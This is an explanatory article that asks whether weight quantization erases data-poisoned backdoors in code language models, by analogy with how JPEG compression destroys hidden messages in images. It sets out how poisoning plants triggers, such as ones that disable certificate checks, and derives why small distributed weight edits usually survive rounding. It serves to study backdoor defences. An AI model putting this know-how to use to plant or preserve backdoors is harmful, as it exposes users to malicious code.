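# Does lossy compression destroy hidden payloads, and does that predict whether quantization erases backdoors in code language models?

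## Hidden payloads, lossy compression and model quantization

Lossy compression, such as JPEG for photographs, makes a file smaller by discarding detail that its users are unlikely to miss. Quantization similarly shrinks a language model by storing its internal numbers, called weights, in fewer bits. A model that once needed a data-centre graphics card can then fit on a laptop.

Lossy compression is a long-standing problem for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object. A text hidden in the faint detail of a photograph is often lost when the photograph is saved as a JPEG, because JPEG compression discards faint detail. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden association in a language model that makes it produce an attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, might erase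 a backdoor much as JPEG compression erases a hidden message. This possibility matters most for models that write code, because people run their output.

Whether quantization erases backdoors matters to anyone who downloads a 4-bit code model. Running a model on one's own machine now usually means downloading a quantized file from a public registry, as Patodiya (2026) points out in *Broken on Arrival*, and often someone other than the model's maker has done the conversion. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They measured a fivefold rise in quantization and describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage models. Patodiya found no record of a functional test in the registry pages or file metadata, and even a functional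 test would check only that the file works, a much lower bar than safety. The downloader therefore gets weights that have undergone lossy compression and that several strangers may have handled, and would benefit if the compression removed any backdoors they had added.

Quantization can destroy a model's abilities. Patodiya ran all 305 eligible code-capable files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found seven that had lost nearly all ability to program. Four were low-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a three-billion-parameter model whose 4-bit version solves about 80% of the same test problems. Quantization can also do subtler damage. *Secure or Suspect* (2025) reports how often models refer to software packages that do not exist. For a model with half a billion parameters, the rate on one set of questions rose from 40.6% at full precision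 to 43.0% at 8 bits; on another set it rose from 53.6% to 98.8% at 4 bits.

None of this settles whether quantization would weaken or strengthen a backdoor. In *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025) tested the question on models that turn English questions into database queries. They thought either outcome was possible, because the loss of precision might weaken the link between trigger and output, but rounding might also exaggerate some values and make the backdoor more prominent.

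### Hiding a message in an ordinary object

In steganography, as *Information Hiding Techniques* (Thampi, 2008) describes it, a sender uses a key to embed a message in a harmless cover. The altered cover then passes an observer who should suspect nothing, and a receiver who holds the key extracts the message.

The cover has to contain redundant data or noise for the message to replace, and a photograph has plenty. Each pixel of a greyscale image is a number from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 142 and 143, so the sender can store one bit of the message in the last binary digit of each pixel. An image of 512 by 512 pixels can then hold 262,144 hidden bits, or 32 kilobytes, roughly five thousand words of plain text.

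Such a message is easy to lose. Thampi describes one scheme that hides bits in ordinary prose by using one space after a full stop for 0 and two spaces for 1. Many word processors automatically remove the extra spaces, which destroys the message even if nobody intended to attack it.

Watermarking uses related techniques to embed information that is usually about the cover itself, such as who owns it or which customer received the copy. The owner wants the watermark to survive ordinary handling, and designers can build robust watermarks that stay readable after JPEG compression. Lossy compression therefore does not always destroy hidden messages.

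A designer has to balance capacity, invisibility and robustness, because improving one tends to worsen another. Capacity is the amount of data hidden in the cover. Invisibility is how little the cover changes, as judged by eye or by a statistical test. Robustness is how much processing the message survives. If the sender of the 32-kilobyte message protects it against damage by writing every bit nine times, so that the receiver can take a majority vote, capacity falls to about 3.6 kilobytes. Altering each pixel by 20 levels instead of one would also make the message more robust, but the picture would look grainy.

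### JPEG, step by step

The International Telecommunication Union approved the JPEG standard, *Recommendation T.81* (1992), in September 1992, and it is still in force. The usual lossy method for a greyscale image works as follows.

The encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the numbers run from −128 to 127. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the amount of one wave pattern in the block, from a flat tone up to the finest alternation of light and dark. With $f(x,y)$ for the pixels and $F(u,v)$ for the coefficients,

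$$F(u,v)=\tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $C(0)=1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C$ equals 1 for every other index. Nothing has gone missing at this point. An inverse transform gives back the pixels, apart from tiny errors of computer arithmetic. The transform is useful because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, so most of a block's content collects in a few slow-wave coefficients and the rest sit close to zero.

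Next comes quantization. A table supplies a separate step $Q(u,v)$ for each of the 64 coefficients, and the encoder divides and rounds:

$$F^Q(u,v)=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

The decoder later multiplies by the same step. In the standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the flat-tone coefficient and 61 for the fastest purely horizontal wave. A flat-tone coefficient of 37 gives 2.31 after division, is stored as 2, and is decoded as 32. A coefficient of 20 for the horizontal wave gives 0.33, so it is stored and decoded as 0. Every whole number from −30 to 30 in that position also becomes 0, so no decoder can recover the original value.

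JPEG uses coarser quantization steps where the eye notices errors less. The standard lets users choose the quantization table, and halving its example values usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the original. The "quality" slider in photo software typically scales the table up or down.

Finally, the encoder reads the 64 integers in zigzag order, starting with the slow waves, so that the zeros bunch together at the end. It then packs the integers with Huffman or arithmetic coding, which are lossless methods like those used in a zip file.

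A greyscale JPEG loses its information in the rounding. Colour files commonly lose some more beforehand, when the encoder shrinks the colour channels. A message hidden in the last digits of pixel values is unlikely to survive the rounding, because changing one pixel by one level moves the flat-tone coefficient by an eighth and every other coefficient by at most a quarter, while the smallest rounding step in the example table is 10. Changes to many pixels can add up, so a cleverer scheme may fare better.

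### Rounding the weights of a model

A language model is stored as large matrices of numbers called weights. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying vectors by these matrices, so the weights determine its output for a given input. At full precision, each weight takes 16 or 32 bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 3.5 gigabytes plus some bookkeeping data at 4 bits.

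Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without any retraining. The basic recipe, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, set out and which Hussain and colleagues repeat, scales a group of weights $A$ by the largest absolute value in the group:

$$A^{\text{int8}}=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\times A}{\mathrm{absmax}(A)}\right)=\mathrm{round}(c\cdot A)$$

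Here 127 is the largest integer in the symmetric 8-bit range from −127 to 127, and $c$ is the quantization constant. To use the model, the software divides the stored integers by $c$ to recover approximate weights. The quantization step, which is the gap between neighbouring recovered values, is therefore $1/c$, or absmax(A)/127. Symmetric 4-bit quantization uses the range from −7 to 7, so 7 replaces 127.

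If the largest weight in a group is 0.1, the 8-bit step is 0.1/127, about 0.0008, and the 4-bit step is 0.1/7, about 0.014. The table shows the arithmetic for a single weight of 0.0372, and its lower rows show the effect of adding an unusually large weight of 1.0 to the same group.

| Bits | Largest weight in group | Step | Stored integer | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 47 | 0.0370 |
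| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0143 | 3 | 0.0429 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.0079 | 5 | 0.0394 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1429 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes the outlier problem. One large value stretches the scale, so most of the available integers go nearly unused and ordinary weights round to zero. The damage depends on how many weights share a scale. Per-tensor scaling uses a single constant for a whole matrix, so one outlier makes the step coarser for millions of weights. Per-block scaling gives each short run of weights its own constant, which confines an outlier's effect to its block. QLoRA uses blocks of 64 weights. Storing a 32-bit constant for each block adds half a bit per weight, which Dettmers and colleagues reduce to about 0.127 bits by quantizing the constants as well.

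"4-bit" is thus a loose description. Dettmers and colleagues introduced the NF4 format, which spaces its sixteen levels so that each should receive about the same number of weights. Because trained weights follow roughly a bell curve around zero, the gaps between levels are narrow near zero and wide at the edges. The GGUF files in Ollama's library follow another convention, with scales for each block and a fixed mix of precisions across the parts of the model. Their makers can also supply an importance matrix, which contains statistics from sample text that indicate which rounding errors matter most. For the Qwen model that had lost its ability to program, Patodiya rebuilt the files from the same original weights, with the same mix of precisions, but added an importance matrix. At three of the four failing levels, the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 of 164 problems. Two files with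 the same nominal bit width can differ that much in what they preserve, so a finding about one quantizer may not apply to another.

JPEG and absolute-maximum quantization both divide each value by a step size, round the result, and multiply it by the step size again. JPEG's example step sizes come from experiments on human vision, while absolute-maximum quantization derives its step size from the weight with the largest absolute value.

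### Backdoors in models that write code

For example, a model that writes Python functions could have a harmless backdoor. Whenever a request mentioned a certain made-up project name, the model would end the function with a comment wishing the reader a pleasant afternoon. It would answer all other requests with normal code. The project name is the trigger, and the comment is the target behaviour. A user who never typed the name would have no reason to suspect anything.

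Real attackers want backdoors that cause harm. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that a trigger phrase in a function's documentation can lead a model to write code that turns off certificate checking, so the program no longer verifies which server it is talking to. Attackers can also target models that read code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, consider tools that summarize proposed changes for human reviewers. A backdoored summarizer could give a reassuring description of harmful code, and the reviewer might merge it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes how poisoned examples can make code search rank malicious code higher for chosen queries.

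Attackers usually create a backdoor through data poisoning during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. They add examples whose input contains the trigger and whose answer contains the target behaviour. Training adjusts the weights to make every answer in the dataset more likely, including the poisoned ones. Because the trigger is the best available predictor of the poisoned answers, the model learns to associate the trigger with them. The clean examples preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

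Wang and colleagues implanted backdoors in code summarizers with 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, or 0.004% of the data. With 20 among 300,000, more than 80% of triggered inputs activated the backdoor, and a widely used screening method caught none of the poisoned samples. Their models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) are much smaller than current coding assistants, and the result also depended on training settings. At one poisoning rate, an attack on CodeT5 succeeded over 30% of the time with a batch size of 1 but failed completely at larger batch sizes. The number of samples needed can therefore vary, but the result is evidence against the idea that an attacker must control a sizeable share of the data.

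*Securing Code Understanding* cites work in which poisoned pre-trained models kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, as quantization does, so this result gives some reason to doubt that quantization would erase backdoors. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) groups defences into detection, removal and prevention. Quantization, if it worked, would be a removal method that many users already apply without intending it as a defence.

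Much fine-tuning today goes through an adapter. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the base weights $W$ and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them, so that a layer which used to compute $Y=XW$ now computes

$$Y = XW + s\,XL_1L_2$$

where $X$ is the layer's input and $s$ is a fixed scaling number. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that $L_1$ has 16 columns and $L_2$ has 16 rows, contains 131,072. Dettmers and colleagues give 26 megabytes as the size of a typical adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model, against 5,048 megabytes for the 4-bit base. People share adapters as separate downloads, and a poisoned fine-tuning run can leave its backdoor in one of these small files.

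Whether quantization rounds an adapter's weights depends on whether the adapter is kept separate from the base model or merged into it first. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) describes QLoRA as storing the base weights at 4 bits, converting them back to higher precision for computation, and adding the adapter's contribution at that higher precision. Rounding therefore changes the base weights but not the adapter weights that hold a backdoor. If someone merges the adapter into the base by adding $sL_1L_2$ to $W$ and then quantizes the result, the rounding acts on the sum.

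Researchers measure a backdoor by giving the model inputs that contain the trigger and counting how many produce the target behaviour. The share that do is the attack success rate (ASR). If 200 requests mention the made-up project name and 150 of the resulting functions end with the friendly comment, the ASR is 75%. ASR can be misleading on its own. A model that adds the comment to everything scores 100% without responding to the trigger, so Wang and colleagues also report a false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the target behaviour. A model badly damaged by quantization, like the seven files in Patodiya's census, might well score near zero on a target that requires coherent code. A lower ASR after quantization is therefore an improvement only if clean utility, the model's performance on ordinary inputs, holds up.

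### Two things called a payload

The word "payload" makes the comparison with images seem closer than it is. In steganography, the payload is stored data with a length in bits. A decoder extracts it, and one can compare the extracted copy with the original bit by bit. Hussain and colleagues use "payload" for the output that an attacker wants from a model when the trigger is present, which is a behaviour rather than stored data. The weights need not store the text of the friendly comment as a string that a decoder could extract. They only have to make that text the most likely continuation when the project name appears.

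Weights can also serve as a cover in the older sense. Someone can hide a file in the low-order digits of a model's weights, just as they can hide text in the last digits of pixel values, and the file need not affect the model's outputs. "Hidden message" is the clearer name for such data, in pictures or in weights, and "target behaviour" is the clearer name for what a backdoor produces. Rounding can corrupt a hidden message by changing digits that the decoder needs, but it removes a target behaviour only if it changes what the model computes when the trigger is present.

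## Theory: when a small hidden change survives rounding

A hidden message and a backdoor both start as small changes to a long list of numbers. Rounding works the same way on a cosine coefficient and a model weight, so the same arithmetic applies to both. Rounding does not necessarily erase small changes.

### One number and one step

Let $D$ be the quantization step and $d$ a small amount added to a number before rounding. Usually the addition doesn't change the rounded value. At the 4-bit step of 0.0143 from the earlier table, a weight of 0.0372 rounds to 0.0429. Adding 0.0007 gives 0.0379, which still rounds to 0.0429. But a weight of 0.0496 is just below 0.05, where the stored integer changes from 3 to 4. Adding 0.0007 gives 0.0503, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.0429 to 0.0571.

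Rounding cuts the number line into cells of width $D$ and replaces every number in a cell with the value at the cell's centre. If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, a push of size $d$ takes it over the edge with probability $d/D$, which is about one in twenty here. Nineteen times out of twenty the change vanishes, and the remaining time it comes out twenty times too large. The average change is

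$$\frac{d}{D}\times D+\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)\times 0=d,$$

which is exactly what went in. A decoder that reads each number separately will therefore miss nearly all of the changes, while a sum over many numbers keeps the whole change on average.

All of this depends on the numbers being evenly spread within their cells. Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, make the same assumption for cells that are small compared with the variation in the signal. The rounding error then has a mean square of $D^2/12$, so a typical error is about $0.29D$. When numbers cluster around the centres of cells, the assumption fails and small changes disappear.

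### Flipping the last digit of every pixel

The 512-by-512 picture from earlier carries a message in the last binary digit of every pixel. If the message bits look random, half of the pixels already have the right last digit and the other half change by one level, so the mean squared change is ½ per pixel. JPEG's cosine transform, like a rotation, preserves the sum of the squares of a block's 64 values, so the mean squared change per coefficient is also ½. A typical coefficient moves by $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.7.

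The steps in the JPEG standard's example table for brightness run from 10 to 121. Common software uses that table unaltered at "quality 50", though *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that the same nominal quality does different amounts of damage in different implementations and on different images. If the coefficients are evenly spread in their cells, flipping the pixels' last digits moves a coefficient into another cell about 5.6% of the time at a step of 10 and 0.5% of the time at a step of 121. Across the whole table, only about one coefficient per block changes cell, although the sender put 64 bits into the block. Recovering those bits is harder still because JPEG's own rounding errors typically shift the decoded pixels by more than one level, which scrambles their last digits.

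The message is even less likely to survive if the cover was already a JPEG when the sender altered it, because its coefficients then start at the centres of their cells, as far as possible from any edge. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) analysed a closely related case in *Improving Dither Modulation based Robust Steganography by Overflow Suppression*. When software decodes a JPEG, it rounds the pixels to whole numbers, which gives each coefficient an error with variance 1/12. A second compression removes that error with probability 0.916 if the step is 1, 0.9995 if the step is 2, and practically 1 if the step is 3 or more.

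Flipping pixel digits causes a larger error than rounding does, 0.7 against 0.29. But with a step of 10, a coefficient must shift by 5 to round to a different value, about seven times the typical shift, so recompressing with the same table would almost always restore the original coefficients and erase the message. Zeng and colleagues found the main exception in blocks whose decoded values fall outside the range a pixel can hold. Software clips those values, which can move coefficients much further than rounding does.

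### Adding up many small changes

Suppose instead that the sender only wants to convey that a mark is present. The sender takes 4,096 evenly spread numbers and shifts each by $D/20$, up or down according to a secret pattern. After rounding, a detector with the pattern and the original numbers subtracts the originals, reverses the sign of each difference where the shift was down, and adds up all the differences.

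About 205 of the 4,096 numbers will have rounded to a different value because of the mark, each by a full step in the direction of the pattern. Together they contribute $205D$, the same as 4,096 shifts of $D/20$. The rounding errors add up too, but they point both ways and mostly cancel. If they are independent, their total is typically $D\sqrt{4096/12}$, or about $18.5D$. For $N$ numbers, the ratio of mark to noise is

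$$\frac{Nd}{D\sqrt{N/12}}=\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{12N},$$

which is about 11 in this example. Noise alone would practically never produce a sum that large.

Because the ratio grows only with the square root of how many numbers carry the mark, a very faint mark needs many of them. A ratio of 5, still comfortable for detection, takes 833 numbers at $d=D/20$ and nearly 21,000 at $d=D/100$. Spreading the mark also reduces capacity, since the last digits of 4,096 pixels could have held 4,096 bits and the spread mark conveys a single yes or no.

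### Spread-spectrum watermarking

In the 1990s Ingemar Cox and colleagues built a watermarking method on this kind of sum. Their patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, uses an idea from radio, where a transmitter can spread a narrow signal over such a wide band that each frequency carries hardly any energy. In the patent's example, the watermark is a list of 1,000 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The owner adds small multiples of them to the image's largest cosine coefficients, excluding the one for average brightness. Someone who knows the list and where the numbers were added can combine the weak signals into a strong one, but an attacker without this information has to add a lot of noise to every frequency, which ruins the picture.

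According to the patent, the mark should go in the largest coefficients, even though viewers notice those, because a mark in the fine detail is easy to remove. Blurring the image slightly strips out the detail with little visible loss. Rounding is another reason to use the largest coefficients. Most fast-wave coefficients lie close to zero, in the middle of a wide cell whose edges are at $-D/2$ and $D/2$. A small push almost never carries them over an edge, so the average change that survives is close to zero, and adding up the changes from more coefficients does not help. The large slow-wave coefficients range over many cells, and JPEG also gives them finer steps.

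The detector in this scheme compares the marked image with the original. Chen and Wornell point out that without the original, the picture itself acts as noise. If the 4,096 numbers in the example vary by about $5D$ from one to the next, and the detector cannot subtract them, the ratio falls from 11 to about 0.6.

### Quantization index modulation

Chen and Wornell's alternative, quantization index modulation, makes the rounding carry the message. Yin and Ke (2020), in *Robust adaptive steganography based on dither modulation and modification with re-compression*, describe a version for JPEG coefficients. The sender divides the number line into cells of width $q$ and labels them 0 and 1 in turn. To hide a bit, the sender moves the coefficient to the centre of the nearest cell with the right label. The decoder only has to see which cell the coefficient is in. For a coefficient $x$ and a bit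 $m$, the new value is

$$y=2q\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x-\delta_m}{2q}\right)+\delta_m,\qquad \delta_0=0,\quad \delta_1=q.$$

With $q=16$, the flat-tone coefficient of 37 from the JPEG example becomes 32 to carry a 0 and 48 to carry a 1. If the sender chose 48 and someone later compresses the image with a step of 11, the coefficient becomes 44. That is still in the cell around 48, so the decoder reads 1. With a step of 35, the coefficient becomes 35, which is in the cell around 32, so the decoder reads 0.

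A marked value at the centre of its cell is $q/2$ from the edge, and rounding with a later step $q'$ moves it by at most $q'/2$. The bit therefore always survives if $q'$ is smaller than $q$. Zeng and colleagues use this comparison to explain why such messages tend to survive recompression at a higher quality than the cover image's and fail at a lower one. The guarantee does not cover values elsewhere in the cell. Yin and Ke traced many errors to coefficients that earlier schemes had left in place, sometimes close to an edge, because those coefficients already had the right label.

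This robustness requires a larger change to the cover. If the coefficients start out evenly spread, the sender moves each by up to $q$, with a mean squared change of $q^2/3$. However, the original image no longer acts as noise, because the decoder reads the label without knowing where the coefficient started. Senders commonly also shift the whole grid by a pseudo-random amount, known as dither, which the receiver must know. *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) points out that this shift can double as a secret key.

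The two ideas can also be combined. Chen and Wornell's spread-transform dither modulation computes a weighted sum of many samples and applies the labelled cells to the sum, which spreads the resulting change thinly over all the samples. In their comparison with ordinary spread-spectrum marking, the decoder lacks the original. When the cover signal is 30 decibels stronger than the processing noise, the combined method's signal-to-noise ratio is 28.8 decibels higher, a factor of roughly 750. Most of the gain comes from removing the cover as a source of noise.

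Someone could mark a model's weights in the same way. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) puts the capacity of the basic method at about one bit per number. But ordinary data poisoning changes a great many weights by small amounts, without placing them at the centres of rounding cells, so the spread-spectrum sum is the better guide to how rounding affects it.

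### The same sum inside a language model

A watermark detector multiplies many numbers by a known pattern and adds up the results. A linear layer in a language model does much the same, since each of its outputs is a weighted sum, $\sum_i x_i w_i$, over the layer's $n$ inputs $x_i$. If an attacker has changed the weights $w_i$ in a pattern, the effects of those changes add up when the input resembles the pattern.

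The simplest change to analyse is a rank-one update, the kind that a LoRA adapter of rank 1 makes once someone merges it into the base weights. It gives every output the same pattern over the inputs, scaled up or down. Take one output, and suppose that the update changes each of its weights by $r$, upwards or downwards according to a sign $s_i$. Suppose also that a triggered input matches the pattern perfectly, so that $x_i=c\,s_i$ for some constant $c$. The update then shifts the output by

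$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c\,s_i)(r\,s_i)=ncr.$$

Now the model's owner rounds the updated weights with step $D$. Each weight picks up an error with mean square $D^2/12$, and the input multiplies each error by $c$ or $-c$. If the errors are independent, they change the output by typically $cD\sqrt{n/12}$. The ratio of the update's effect to the rounding noise is

$$\frac{ncr}{cD\sqrt{n/12}}=\frac{r}{D}\sqrt{12n}.$$

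This is the watermark formula with $r$ in place of $d$ and the number of inputs in place of $N$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and an update of $r=D/20$, the attack's effect on a triggered input is again about 11 times the typical rounding noise, even though about 95% of the stored integers for that output are the same as they would have been without the attack. Comparing the two quantized files weight by weight would therefore understate how much of the attack had survived.

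Few inputs will match the pattern perfectly. The degree of match is the cosine of the angle between the input and the update, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, and the general ratio is

$$\cos\theta\;\frac{r}{D}\sqrt{12n}.$$

At a cosine of 0.3, the ratio in the example drops to 3.3. An unrelated input has a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, which gives a ratio of about 0.17, no better than for a single weight.

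There is some reason to expect triggered inputs to match the weight change. When a training step adjusts a linear layer, it changes each weight in proportion to the layer's input on that example times an error signal at the output. Each step on a poisoned example therefore adds a multiple of that example's input to the weights, and the trigger is part of what the poisoned inputs share. Real training also includes clean examples, and popular optimizers rescale the step for each weight separately, so the cosine will normally be below 1, by an amount that has to be measured.

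This illustrative calculation assumes that the weights are evenly spread within their cells, that the rounding errors are independent of one another, and that the model is a single linear layer. The last assumption is the least realistic. A language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear operations between them, and rounding errors in the early layers disturb the inputs to the later ones. A backdoor may also be spread over many layers, so both its effect and the noise can build up from layer to layer. A ratio of 11 in one layer cannot be converted into an attack success rate. That would also require knowing how much more likely the backdoored model is to produce the target behaviour than its ordinary answer, because the smaller this margin is, the less noise it may take to make the backdoor fail.

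Under the formula, an update can still be too small to survive. With 4,096 inputs and a perfect match, the ratio falls below 1 once $r$ is smaller than about $D/222$. A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate could plausibly produce changes that small. A coarser format raises $D$, so an update must be larger to reach the threshold. Survival therefore depends heavily on the size of the update relative to the step, which experiments can measure directly by following known weight edits through quantization.

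### What one outlier does to the step

An attacker has some control over $r$, but the quantizer sets $D$. Under absolute-maximum scaling, a single outlier can increase $D$ for a whole matrix.

The table shows what happens to an update of $r=0.0007$ in a layer with 4,096 inputs. The layer's weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the triggered input matches the update perfectly. In the table's bottom two rows, the layer also has one weight of 1.0.

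| Bits | Largest weight | Step | Weights rounded to zero | Effect of update ÷ rounding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 2% | 197 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0143 | 28% | 11 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.0079 | 16% | 20 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1429 | 99.96% | 0.02 |

The first three ratios come from the formula. The formula would give 1.1 for the last row, but its assumption of even spread fails there. The cell around zero now reaches from −0.071 to 0.071 and contains nearly all the weights, most of them far from its edges, so only about 1% of the update's average effect survives rounding. The noise is also different, because the error in each weight is now roughly the whole weight.

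So one outlier and a coarse format can erase a backdoor, but they also erase 99.96% of the ordinary weights in that matrix, and the layer stops working. Rounding does not distinguish the attacker's change from the ordinary weights, so rounding coarsely enough to erase this update would leave a useless model.

Practical quantizers avoid this situation. If each block of 64 weights has its own scale, as in QLoRA, the outlier flattens only the other 63 weights in its block. Assuming that the rest of the layer keeps a step of 0.0143, the ratio falls from 11 to about 9. Quantizers can also clip outliers. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes clipping in its general formula for rounding, which gives a weight outside the available range the value of the nearest limit. A quantizer can then keep the small step and store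 the weight of 1.0 as 0.1. This causes a large error in one weight but avoids flattening thousands of others, though it works poorly if the model relies heavily on that one weight. Both methods are meant to protect the model's ordinary abilities, but they also protect a backdoor in the same matrix.

### Would an ideal compressor leave any room?

So far the compressor has been a fixed rounding rule. A better compressor might destroy more hidden content, and according to an old argument, a perfect one would destroy all of it.

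A lossy image compressor saves space by treating pictures that look alike as interchangeable. An ideal one would sort all possible pictures into groups that no viewer could tell apart and store only the group's number. An imperceptible watermark, by definition, leaves a picture in the same group, so the marked and unmarked pictures would compress to the same file and no decoder could recover the mark. *Strict Authentication Watermarking with JPEG Compression (SAW-JPEG) for Medical Images* (2011) draws this conclusion and adds that robust watermarks are possible only because existing compressors fall short of the ideal.

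Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, reach a similar bound by comparing lossy with lossless compression. A lossless compressor has to record which member of a group of equivalent files it received, and a lossy one does not. The difference in size between the two compressed files is an upper limit on what a sender can hide by choosing among equivalent members. They also note that if compression were perfect, so that every string of bits decompressed to a plausible picture, a sender could run an encrypted message through the decompressor and send the resulting picture. The message would then determine what the picture showed instead of being hidden in redundant detail. They conclude that hiding information would usually be either trivial or impossible if compression were efficient, though they stress that the argument is not a rigorous proof. Anderson's earlier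 paper, *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, likewise bases the security of hidden communication on the inefficiency of practical compression.

Real watermarks rely on the gap between actual and ideal compressors. Anderson and Petitcolas mention audio marks that are just loud enough to survive MPEG compression and just too quiet for people to hear. As compressors improve, that gap narrows. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) found that to survive compression, a mark has to subtly alter parts of the image that people perceive, because the compressor removes most of the rest. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) similarly argued that when a generative model redraws an image and keeps only what matters to people, it need not keep a mark they cannot see.

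A compressor can preserve a hidden message if it is designed to. Maor and Merhav (2003) studied systems that embed and compress in one operation, and characterized the smallest compressed file that can carry a message of a given length at a given level of distortion. In these systems, part of the bit budget goes to the message. The ideal-compressor argument concerns messages that the compressor is not designed to keep.

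Applying the argument to models requires replacing "looks the same" with "behaves the same". Anderson and Petitcolas do this for ordinary software. A software company can mark each copy of a program by swapping fragments of code for equivalent ones, but a pirate who knows all the same equivalences can swap them again and block the mark. For a language model, two sets of weights could count as interchangeable if they give nearly the same outputs on a large collection of clean inputs. A well-made backdoored model and its clean counterpart would then be interchangeable, because the attacker preserved performance on clean inputs and the backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears. An ideal compressor using that standard would store the same file for both, so the decompressed model's response to the trigger could not depend on whether anyone had poisoned the original.

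In principle, then, compression could remove a backdoor without anybody knowing the trigger. The compressor would have to be able to replace the weights with any others that behave the same on clean data, and it would have to favor the shortest description. Common quantizers meet neither condition.

### What real quantizers preserve

Round-to-nearest is the furthest from the ideal. It uses no data and rounds each weight independently, so it cannot distinguish weights that matter on clean inputs from those that matter only when a trigger is present. It keeps each weight as close as possible to its value before quantization, which in a poisoned model includes the attacker's change.

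GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods for language models, do use data. Their users supply a calibration set, a small sample of typical text, and the software runs it through the model to see what inputs each layer receives. Chen and colleagues give the usual target for this kind of layer-by-layer quantization. With $X$ for the layer's inputs on the calibration text, $W$ for the original weights and $\hat W$ for the rounded ones, the quantizer tries to minimise

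$$\lVert XW-X\hat W\rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet reached to make up for the errors so far. AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, looks for the input channels that carry the largest values on the calibration text. It scales up the weights on those channels before rounding, so that they suffer smaller relative errors, and scales the corresponding inputs down to compensate.

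This target measures error against the output of the model that the user supplied. If that model is poisoned, its weights are $W=W_0+U$, where $W_0$ is the weights it would have had without the attack and $U$ is the attacker's change. If the calibration text never activates the backdoor, $XU$ is close to zero, and any candidate $\hat W$ gets nearly the same score against $W$ as against $W_0$. Keeping or removing the backdoor therefore has almost no effect on the score that the quantizer optimizes.

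Such a quantizer could often remove the hidden change. Chen and colleagues describe rounding as a choice, for each weight, between the grid value just below and the one just above. If the attacker moved each weight by $D/20$, the honest twin has the same two options for about 19 weights in 20. The quantizer could therefore round most weights to the values they would have in a rounded version of the honest twin. But the search starts from the poisoned weights and is designed to reproduce their outputs, so it would find that version only by luck.

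GPTQ could still damage a backdoor by accident. It adjusts later weights to offset earlier errors, so the errors are not independent. They tend to cancel on kinds of input that are common in the calibration text, and the remaining error falls mainly on kinds that are rare there. A triggered input may well be one of the rare kinds, and would then suffer more noise than the formula for independent errors predicts. Similarly, AWQ gives more protection to a backdoor that works through channels with large activations on ordinary text than to one that relies on channels with small activations. If the calibration set happened to contain the trigger, both methods would be more likely to preserve the backdoor, because the target behaviour would be part of the output they are designed to reproduce.

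## Image experiments: which hidden messages survive JPEG

Researchers have tested whether hidden messages survive JPEG compression in many thousands of photographs, partly because social networks often recompress uploaded pictures. The arithmetic of rounding implies that JPEG should erase messages stored digit by digit, but not those spread over many numbers or placed on a coarse grid.

Most of the experiments report one of two scores. Bit accuracy is the share of hidden bits that the decoder gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Whole-message recovery is the share of images whose entire message is decoded without error, which is much stricter for long messages. If one bit in a thousand is wrong, bit accuracy is 99.9%, but a 5,000-bit message with independent errors is fully recovered less than 1% of the time.

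### Messages that recompression breaks

Early work hid messages in the less important bits of pixels. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated pictures, calls this method not very robust to common image processing. That agrees with the earlier estimate that such a message moves only about one JPEG coefficient per block into another cell.

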